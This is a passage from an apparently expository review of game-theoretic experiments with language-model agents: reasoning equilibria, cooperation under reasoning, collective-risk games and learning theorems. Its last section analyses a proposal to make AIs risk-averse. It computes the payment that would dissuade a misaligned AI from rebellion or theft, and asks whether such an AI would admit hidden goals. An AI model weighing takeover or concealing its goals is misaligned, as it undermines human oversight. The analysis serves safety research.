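Zhu identifies the pair "exploit" and "counter" as a reasoning equilibrium and gives player A's expected payoff as 0.075. This figure is wrong. If it were right, the pair would not be an equilibrium, because player D could switch to "randomise" and lose nothing. Against "counter", A's average payoff is −0.1 from rock, 0 from paper and 0.1 from scissors. A's "exploit" prompt leads to rock and scissors equally often, so A's expected payoff is zero. The other three pairs also have an expected payoff of zero, so all four are reasoning equilibria.

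The example still shows how a reasoning equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. With "exploit" and "counter", neither player uses the Nash probabilities of one-third. If D could choose its action freely, it would always play scissors and win 0.4 per round on average, but neither of its prompts produces that behaviour. The reasoning equilibrium would disappear if D added the prompt "always play scissors" and its model followed it. Predicting a reasoning equilibrium therefore requires knowing which prompts each player would consider.

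Against a fixed opponent, a longer list of prompts can never hurt a player, since the player can ignore the additions. Zhu points out that a longer list can hurt in a game, because the opponent may respond to the new options. In the five-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that becomes able to count to five gives its opponent a reason to stop cooperating.

### Does more reasoning bring play closer to equilibrium?

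Some language models have a setting that limits how much they reason before answering. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 played the bluffing game Avalon and reasoned for an average of 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. Few experiments vary only this setting; most compare different models or ask one model to write out its reasoning.

In one-off social dilemmas, more reasoning has usually brought play closer to equilibrium and so lowered cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked GPT-4o to keep its points or contribute them to a group of four. Each contributed point was doubled and split equally among the group, so the giver got back only half a point. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it followed 15 reasoning steps. Most of the fall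 came within the first five or six steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one published list ends with an instruction to ensure self-interest, so the content of the steps may explain part of the effect.

Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 16%. These are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, its cooperation fell only from 100% to 96% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 99% to 93% in the group game.

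*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models were more likely to let others pay for a shared project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, but this too compares different models. The gap may have closed since, as *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first.

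Reasoning has a different effect in games where players need to coordinate or be unpredictable. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. They measured how far the models' action frequencies were from the nearest Nash equilibrium. A distance of 0 means an exact match, and a distance of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma means both players always cooperated. Each cell gives the average distance without reasoning, then with step-by-step reasoning.

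| Game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.04, 0.04 | 2.00, 0.00 | 2.00, 0.44 | 2.00, 0.29 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Stag hunt | 0.00, 0.29 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.00, 0.05 | 0.00, 0.21 |
| Matching pennies | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.02, 0.25 | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.06, 0.59 |

Reasoning moved the three larger models towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it increased the distance from equilibrium in 10 of the 12 cells for the other games. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the battle of the sexes, pairs that answered without reasoning nearly always settled on the outcome that player A preferred. With reasoning, player B began to insist on its own preference, and the pairs coordinated less often.

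The low distances from equilibrium in matching pennies overstate how well the models played without reasoning. The larger models matched the equilibrium frequencies by switching often between heads and tails, a pattern an opponent can learn to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models no longer always cooperated when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

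In repeated games, cooperation can also be an equilibrium when players don't know which round is the last, so less cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that play is closer to equilibrium. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but the group as a whole earned less. *SODE* (2026) found that presenting a game as a long-term interaction can restore reciprocity in reasoning models.

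Newer reasoning models differ in how they treat a known last round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three of them played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. With generous partners, all three mostly cooperated. In the last round, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

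The researchers also tested a game in which cooperating is always best for the individual. Older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. The newer models still did better than the older ones with reduced thinking, so part of the improvement may come from training. De Melo and colleagues call for experiments that vary the reasoning budget of a single model in steps.

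A limit on memory can also help language models cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first. It cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% of the time when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, regardless of how many past rounds they could see, so the effect depends on the model.

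More reasoning can also make an agent less successful. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an imposter who had to eliminate crew members without being caught. Raising its reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches, because it kept waiting for a moment without witnesses while the crew finished their missions.

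## Do groups of language-model agents play as equilibrium theory predicts?

Groups of language-model agents sometimes play a Nash equilibrium, but many keep playing the same way when a change in incentives moves the equilibrium. An agent that always plays the same way will match the theory in some games by chance. Experiments that vary the stakes or the partners therefore reveal more than counting how often agents play an equilibrium.

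*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 games of this kind with one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### A shared target and a risk of losing everything

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group takes everyone's remaining money with probability p. Nobody gets a contribution back. An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units, or 2 per round.

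For players who maximise expected money, with p below 1, there are three cases to check:

- The pool misses the target. Any player who contributed something would have done better to contribute nothing, so the only possible equilibrium is that nobody contributes. This is an equilibrium at every such p, because one player's 40 units cannot fill the pool.
- The pool goes over the target. Someone could have given 2 units less without missing it, so this is never an equilibrium.
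- The pool holds exactly 120. A player who has given x keeps 40 − x. The best deviation is to give nothing, which leaves 40 with probability 1 − p. The player has no reason to deviate if x is at most 40p.

If six players each give at most 40p, the pool can reach 120 only if 240p is at least 120, so an equilibrium that reaches the target exists only when p is at least ½. Each player ends up with 40(1 − p) on average if nobody contributes, and with an average of 20 if the pool holds exactly 120. The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when p is below ½, and by reaching the target when p is above ½.

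### Contributions at different levels of risk

The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach the target. It hinted twice at an equal split and did not specify the model's own goal. Another version used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average total contribution per player in groups of six copies of one model. Each figure is based on ten games.

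| Model | Basic prompt: p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Cash goal stated: p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
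| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the basic prompt, every model except Grok 4.20 gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Their averages on the two sides of the turning point differed by at most 0.2 units. People respond more to the risk. In the original experiment, by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups playing by the same rules filled the pool half the time when p was 0.9 but never when it was 0.1.

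The models wasted money in different ways. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 110 games across the eleven risk levels, and 99.7% of its players gave exactly 2 in every round. That is the best possible result when p is above ½ but a poor one at p = 0.1, where keeping everything earns 36 on average and the equal split earns 20. Grok 4.20 also always reached the target, usually by the seventh round, but each player then put in another 13 units that gained them nothing. Qwen3-235B reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. Its players gave 2 per round for nine rounds, and then 95% of them gave nothing in the last.

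Some of these results are worse for the players than any Nash equilibrium. A player who contributes nothing gets at least 40(1 − p) on average whatever the others do, so no equilibrium can give a player less, and the worst equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, gives exactly that. At risk levels from 0.6 to 0.9, payoffs were below this minimum in all 40 of Qwen3-235B's games, 37 of Grok 4.20's 40, 10 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 40, and none of Claude Haiku 4.5's or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's. At p = 0.6, for example, a Qwen3-235B player had about 22 units left after contributing and a 40% chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of about 9. If nobody had contributed, each player would have averaged 16.

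The same guarantee applies to correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, so if the players care about average money, average play by Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 falls outside those too. Below the turning point, 240 of 250 games paid less than the worst equilibrium, but a very cautious player might prefer the certain 20 there.

### Separating risk attitudes from errors and habits

Risk aversion can explain giving at p = 0.1 only if it is extreme. A player that values an amount of money x at x raised to some power prefers a sure 20 to a 90% chance of 40 only if the power is about 0.15 or lower. Such a player would accept a sure 0.2 points in place of an even chance of 20 points or nothing. In the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues offered, GPT-4.1 treated that chance as worth about 7.6 points and GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5.

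Prospect theory does not explain it either. With the standard estimates for people, a player that counts the money it takes home as a gain would switch to the equal split at a risk of about 29%, and one that counts everything short of 40 as a loss would switch at about 64%. Less extreme risk attitudes move the switching point, but contributions by four of the models showed no switch at any positive risk.

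The best test uses situations in which contributing cannot increase anyone's winnings, whatever the player's attitude to risk. At p = 0, players keep their remaining money even if the pool is empty. Contributing always lowers the giver's payoff and helps nobody else, because money put in the pool is lost. A player that prefers more money to less will therefore give nothing, regardless of how cautious it is, how it weights probabilities or how much it cares about the group's winnings. Giving at p = 0 suggests a fixed habit or some goal other than money. With the basic prompt, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna gave at least 18 units.

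The averages alone cannot rule out random error, because a player choosing 0, 2 or 4 at random would also give 20 units on average over ten rounds. But such a player would give exactly 2 in every round only once in 59,049 games, and every copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so at p = 0. Under quantal response, a player takes worse actions less often than better ones, so at p = 0 it must give less than 20 units on average. Grok 4.20 gave 37.4, so no amount of quantal error can explain its play.

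| Explanation | Giving at p = 0 | Change as p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | Differences between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual risk preferences | None | A switch to 20, or 20 throughout if aversion is extreme | Small |
| Random errors | Some, but less than 20 | A gradual rise | Large |
| Insensitivity to incentives | As much as at other risks | None | Small |

When the prompt stated the cash goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped giving at p = 0. Neutral wording without the goal had little effect on them, so they had probably taken filling the pool to be the task, rather than giving out of habit. Both models still gave about 20 at p = 0.1. They could be extremely risk-averse or following a rule of paying a fair share whenever there is any danger, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

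GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to move from low giving at p = 0.1 to the equal split at p = 0.9. Under the basic prompt it gave 20 units at p = 0.1, probably not because of extreme risk aversion, since stating the goal cut this to 7.7. Those groups still never reached the target, so the 7.7 units per player brought no benefit. Qwen3-235B gave less at every level and never reached the target. Grok 4.20 barely responded to the goal, but rewording the prompt without changing any rules cut its average from 35 to 21, so its giving depends on phrasing and hardly at all on incentives.

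### Correct answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues also asked one player in each group, in separate calls, whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it earned more money on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly all 90 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. These three models changed their answers as the risk rose, but the contributions of the players who answered barely changed, averaging 20.1 units at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9. Qwen3-235B answered every time that contributing nothing earned more, but its players still gave 18 units.

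The answers do not prove that the models ignored what they knew. The question was about averages, and a very cautious agent could answer it correctly and still contribute. The question also supplied both plans, whereas a player choosing a move has to come up with the alternative on its own. The researchers did not ask the question at p = 0, where caution could not justify contributing.

### Play against scripted partners

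A model in a group of copies has partners that tend to behave as it does. To test whether the models respond to others, the researchers grouped one model with five programs that all followed the same rule: always give 0, always give 2, always give 4, or copy the group's average. The model does best by giving nothing if its partners always give 0, because the group cannot reach the target, or if they always give 4, because the group reaches the target without it.

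The models gave something in all 500 games with these two kinds of partner. They played exactly optimally in 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in each of those 186 the equal split was a best reply. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played optimally in 60 of its 200 games, the same number as a program that always gave 2 would have.

Early contributions are defensible, because the model did not know that its partners were programs. Once the pool is full, or too empty to fill in the remaining rounds, no belief about the partners can justify giving more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing after that point, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at most about 1 unit per game. Qwen3-235B gave 12 units after that point when its partners always gave 0, and 8 when they always gave 4. Grok 4.20 gave 11 and 16 units in the same two cases. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up,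 so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this waste, but the other models wasted little when given the same list.

The models did react to their partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, the partners' fixed contribution explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the model gave. The level of risk, including its interaction with the partners' contribution, explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain half for a player that always made the best reply. Some reactions were in the wrong direction. For example, Qwen3-235B gave 30 units when its partners gave nothing and 18 when they contributed their share.

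### Mixed groups

A group that aims for exactly 120 has no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games. The failures came from the last round. When the pool stood at 108 and needed 2 more units from each player, Qwen3-235B gave nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 tend to give more than needed, and five copies of either model reached the target alongside one Qwen3-235B in all 30 games.

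Generous partners encouraged free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 19.1 units when playing with five copies of another model but only 10.5 with five copies of Grok 4.20. It also gave less while the pool was still short, as a player would if it expected others to make up the difference.

That kind of reasoning can fail when every player uses it. In the last round, GPT-5.6 Luna skipped its payment 2% of the time when the group needed it to reach the target, and 53% of the time when the other players' fair shares would have been enough. Groups of only GPT-5.6 Luna reached the target in 92% of games when they entered the last round exactly on schedule, but in 27% when they were slightly ahead, because too many copies skipped at once. A mediator that told one player to skip and the rest to pay could have prevented this.

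### Which models spread by imitation?

Two players in the same group face the same pool and lottery, so whoever gives less earns more on average if p is below 1. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate what would happen if agents copied higher earners. In their calculation, a randomly chosen agent compares itself with another and switches to the other's model with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much more the other earns on average. New models arrive so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears.

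In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, and the lowest contributor has the advantage. In the long run, the population consists of Qwen3-235B 89% of the time at p = 0.1, 66% at p = 0.5 and 47% at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9 this population reaches the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random from the five.

In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite takes over almost completely at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, one Qwen3-235B in a group with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite earns 9.5, while each of the five earns 9.2. In groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each copy earns 20. A population of six has only one group, so a single Qwen3-235B comes out ahead. In a population of 30 with one Qwen3-235B, a copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is grouped with it only 5 times in 29, so it averages about 18, compared with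 9.5 for Qwen3-235B. At this level of risk, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite already comes out ahead in a population of seven.

These calculations bear on the claim that competition will turn AI systems into expected-utility maximisers, because selection can favour only the strategies available to it. At p = 0.1, Qwen3-235B wins in both populations and earns about 19.5 per player. Players who gave nothing would average 36, but none of the five models gave nothing at that risk. At higher risk in the larger population, the winner is a model that contributes 2 per round regardless of the risk.

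The evidence for which model wins is weaker than the evidence that population size matters. With selection a tenth as strong, no model holds more than 34% of a population of six. Without Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna wins at that population size instead. The payoffs also come from the basic prompt, and the share of Qwen3-235B players that skipped the last round ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the prompt's wording.

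### Rigid habits in other games

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found a similar rigidity in older models. It took two experiments first run with people and repeated them with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

The first game was a version of rock–paper–scissors in which rock beat scissors by 4 points to 0, the other wins were 3 to 1, and ties gave each player 2. In equilibrium, players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models chose the three about equally often, so an opponent could average 2.33 points per round instead of 2 by always playing rock. This is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the printed instructions gave only the order of wins, ties and losses, and players had to learn the exact payoffs from feedback.

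Games against simple programs tested the players' ability to learn. One program had an 80% chance of repeating its move after a loss and, after a win, an 80% chance of switching to the move that its last one would beat. After a tie, it chose at random. A player that knew this pattern could expect to finish about 30 wins ahead over 50 rounds. On average, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and the models finished 6.4 behind. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 20 behind. Each model played the program only three times, so the differences between models are uncertain.

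The second experiment varied the chance of another round in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. Permanent cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or about 54%. When the chance rose from 50% to 75%, crossing this threshold, people's cooperation rate rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' rate stayed at 38%.

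The models also reacted to differences in wording that left the game unchanged. A game that lasts one round is the same as a game that continues with probability zero. People cooperated about 10% of the time in the first and 9% in the second, while the models cooperated 16% of the time in the first and 33% in the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 37.5% and 100%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning possible future rounds may be enough to trigger cooperation.

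### Roles, labels and the size of the stakes

The description of a model's role can affect its choices more than its payoffs do. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in 53 scenarios. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green action and a polluting or passive one. The prompts varied in whether they described each role's motives and whether they showed the full table of payoffs.

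In 12 of the scenarios, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and the others to let it happen. Groups whose agents were given role descriptions almost never reached this equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. When agents saw the payoffs but had no role descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it under any condition.

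Qwen2.5-32B did not consistently follow incentives even when it had no role description. In the other 41 scenarios, where the green outcome was an equilibrium, showing it the payoffs without role descriptions cut its success from 96% to 17%. An agent that followed the payoffs should have done well in both sets. The success rate exaggerates the change in individual behaviour, because a group succeeds only if all four agents play their parts. If the green outcome is the only equilibrium and each agent independently chooses its green action 64% of the time, the group succeeds 17% of the time. Without role descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B behaved much like a program that always picks the green action. Its success rate was over 90% in the green scenarios and zero in the others.

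A role description also gives the model a goal. An agent told that it is an activist with certain motives may be pursuing those motives and giving the payoff table little weight. The collective-risk experiment instead told players that only their own cash mattered, and two models gave almost nothing at p = 0. In both studies, the prompt strongly influenced the objective that the agents pursued. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the labels on the actions can do the same.

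Changing the size of the payoffs is another way to test for errors. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. They ran the game in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, with 40 games per setting. If the payoffs are utilities, multiplying them does not change an expected-utility maximiser's choices. An agent that makes quantal errors makes fewer at higher stakes, so it should play closer to constant defection, the equilibrium when the last round is known.

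Cooperation varied with the stakes, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. The direction of the stakes' effect is harder to interpret, because the printed payoffs conflict with the labels. The labels are right only if the numbers are penalties; if they are rewards, the option labelled defection is the cooperative one. Huynh, Pham and colleagues cite a later experiment in which cooperation rose with the stakes, whereas fewer errors would have reduced it.

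### Can agents learn their way to equilibrium?

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) also gives a reason to expect equilibrium play in the long run. It proves that certain agents, without special training for it, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The proof builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always make an exact best reply.

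Kang does not require exact best replies, because language models choose too noisily to play them. The agents sample from their beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its opponent reciprocates cooperation and a 30% chance that it always defects. The agent picks one possibility at random with those odds and plans its best reply to it. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh both possibilities and choose the plan with the highest average payoff. As evidence accumulates, the sampling agent almost always picks the opponent's true strategy, so its replies become nearly optimal.

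The theorem has demanding conditions. Everyone must see all past actions. The agents' initial beliefs must leave room for what their opponents actually do, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The theorem also excludes games, such as rock–paper–scissors, in which any player that commits to a single action and lets the others reply gets less than the lowest payoff the others could force on it if it could reply to them.

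The game with stakes of $4 and $1 is another. The row player would get nothing by committing to either action, but can expect at least $0.80 by randomising. The column player would pay at least $1 after committing, but can limit its expected loss to $0.80 by randomising. The convergence result therefore does not cover the games in which an agent's refusal to randomise causes the most trouble.

Kang tested the theory with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. Some agents played without a special procedure, some predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it, and some sampled a whole strategy for the opponent and planned against it. The results agreed with the theory that predicting the next move is enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, but that cooperation supported by future rewards requires planning. Because the planning agents followed a procedure that builds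 in much of what the theorem assumes, their success is limited evidence about how a model behaves without such a procedure.

The collective-risk games cast doubt on one of the theorem's assumptions for some models, but they do not contradict the theorem, since they lasted ten rounds and the models carried no memory from one game to the next. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the outcome was settled, when no belief about the others could make this a good reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly stopped, so the assumption is more plausible for them. The rock–paper–scissors experiment raises a similar doubt about learning, because most of the models failed to exploit a simple program within 50 rounds.

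In a fairer test, the same agents would play many collective-risk games and remember the results. Copies of Qwen3-235B might then learn that they miss the target if they skip the last payment. Even if they settled on an equilibrium, the theorem would not predict which one. At p = 0.9, giving nothing and splitting the target equally are both equilibria of a single game, but the first is worth 4 units per player and the second is worth 20.

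### Newer and stronger models

These results may not extend to all language models. The five models in the collective-risk games did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and the versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 used do not reason before answering. In the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues studied, newer models were close to risk-neutral. A model that applied the same calculation to the collective-risk game would contribute nothing when p is below ½. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did the calculation correctly when asked and still contributed its share at p = 0.1, so a model's skill with gambles is not enough to predict how it will play.

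Newer models may respond more to payoffs, since they consistently defected in the one-off dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues studied. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 defected at least 98% of the time whether or not another round was likely. This is equilibrium play, but a program that ignored the payoffs and always defected would do the same. Researchers can tell such a program from a model that responds to payoffs by using games in which defection is a mistake. The newer models that De Melo and colleagues tested did cooperate in such a game.

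## What would change if AI agents were deliberately made risk-averse?

Newer language models are close to risk-neutral in small gambles, but developers could train them to be more cautious. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) as a safeguard against misaligned AI, which has goals its developers did not intend. A risk-averse AI of this kind might prefer a small, reliable wage to a gamble on seizing the world's resources.

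A risk-averse agent can still maximise expected utility, and if it does, classical game theory applies to it. But it would get less out of bargaining, and copies of it that shared their winnings could together behave almost as if they were risk-neutral.

### A wage that beats a half-chance of everything

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If it is risk-neutral, even a guaranteed payment would have to exceed half of everything it could seize to dissuade it from rebelling. Humans are unlikely to offer that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe them if they did.

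Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a utility function that levels off:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent accepts and refuses the same gambles however rich it is. The agent ranks gambles in the same order as entropic risk, with α in place of τ. If α is 0.01, having nothing has a utility of 0, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $500 has a utility of 0.993, and no amount of money has a utility above 1.

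In their main example, α is 0.01 and the AI is only 51% confident that humans will keep a promise to pay it. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. The necessary payment x follows in three steps:

1. Rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, however much the AI could seize.
2. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. The second is larger when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.

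An offer of $394 is therefore enough. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − s))

With s still at 50%, an AI that is 90% confident of payment (p) needs $81, and one that is 50.01% confident needs $852. If p is no higher than s, no payment is certain to be enough, because the AI could always have more to gain by seizing resources. The proposal therefore depends much more on whether AIs trust the offer than on its size. An AI that discounts the future at 10% a year would value a wage of about 10 cents a day at $394.

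The exact value of α matters less than one might expect. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about $1,000 gambles, and the payment rises to $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. However, too much risk aversion can make the AI prefer a small theft that is likely to succeed. Given a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 would still prefer the 51% chance of $394, but an AI with α = 0.1 would steal the $10.

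### Why this kind of risk aversion?

Thornley and MacAskill prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to rank-dependent utility partly because CARA satisfies all four axioms of expected utility. A trader therefore cannot exploit a CARA agent through violations of the independence axiom, so the agent has less reason to abandon its preferences if it reflects on them.

They also want the agent to stay cautious when it faces many gambles. Take an agent that values every dollar equally but applies the weighting function w(p) = p². It values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, so it prefers a sure $40. But the total from 100 independent gambles like this will probably be close to $5,000, and the agent values that total at about $4,720. It therefore prefers the 100 gambles to 100 sure payments of $40, which total $4,000.

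An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.01 values one gamble at $38 and 100 independent copies of it at $3,800, so it refuses both the single gamble and the set. The values add up because the average of e^(−αX) for a sum of independent gambles is the product of their separate averages.

CARA also makes training easier. Adding the same unrelated gamble to every option never changes the agent's choice, so trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing what else the agent owns or expects to receive. For the same reason, a game theorist would not need a new payoff table each time the agent became richer.

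Some researchers train models to be risk-averse in a way that does not fit expected utility. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent rare but harmful answers by using conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The method lets users adjust the degree of caution without retraining the model. A game that includes an agent that values its payoffs this way could have no Nash equilibrium, because the agent would sometimes dislike randomising.

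### Weaker bargaining

In John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950, the players choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in utility over what they would get without a deal. Suppose a risk-neutral player and a player with square-root utility divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the risk-neutral player gets x dollars, the product is x × √(100 − x), which is highest when the risk-neutral player gets about $66.70 and the risk-averse player gets only about $33.30.

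The reason is that asking for more risks ending the talks. At an equal split, the risk-neutral player would accept up to about a 2% chance of breakdown to gain one more dollar, while the risk-averse player would accept only about 1%. When the risk-neutral player gets 66.7 dollars and the risk-averse player gets 33.3, both would accept about 1.5%.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern holds whenever two players bargain over riskless outcomes. If a more risk-averse player replaces one of them, the other does at least as well under Nash's solution. The replacement is more risk-averse if its utility function is an increasing concave function of the original player's.

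The disadvantage is much larger for a CARA agent when the stakes are high. The table shows what an agent with α = 0.01 gets under Nash's solution when it bargains with a risk-neutral player.

| Sum to divide | CARA agent's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 | 44% |
| $10,000 | $457 | 4.6% |
| $1 million | $921 | 0.09% |

The agent's existing wealth makes no difference to these figures. Two CARA agents with the same α would split each sum equally, but a company that made its agents less risk-averse than everyone else's would gain an advantage.

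Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to be cautious only about their own resources. They compare such AIs to hedge fund traders, who are risk-averse about their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. For example, a developer could pay a negotiating agent a fixed bonus with a probability proportional to what the user gains. An agent that cared only about its bonus would maximise the user's average gain, whatever its α.

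Risk aversion can also help a bargainer. Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that this can happen when the agreement itself is risky and could leave a player worse off than no agreement. Suppose two players can earn $200 from a project, but player 2 must supply a machine that has a 50% chance of breaking, which would cost player 2 $200. If both are risk-neutral, player 2 gets $150 and player 1 gets $50. If player 2 is instead a CARA agent with α = 0.01, it gets about $170 and player 1 gets about $30, because player 2 needs more compensation for the risk.

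This exception matters for deals with misaligned AIs, because an AI that admits to hidden goals may lose prospects it already has. Suppose admitting them without being paid would leave the AI $200 worse off than staying silent. With α = 0.01, no payment, however large, would persuade it to admit them unless it was more than about 86% confident of being paid. A more risk-averse AI would need to be even more confident, so very cautious AIs might refuse the deals that their caution was supposed to make cheap.

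### Copies that share their winnings

Companies can run many instances of one model at the same time, and Thornley and MacAskill ask how much these instances would care about payments to one another. An instance's attitude could range from valuing $5 for another instance as much as $5 for itself to caring only about its own money. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every instance, which covers both extremes.

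Selfish instances could also agree to share their winnings. Robert Wilson's theory of syndicates, published in 1968, describes how such a group behaves. If n agents with the same α divide a gamble X equally, each values its share at

−(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−αX/n))

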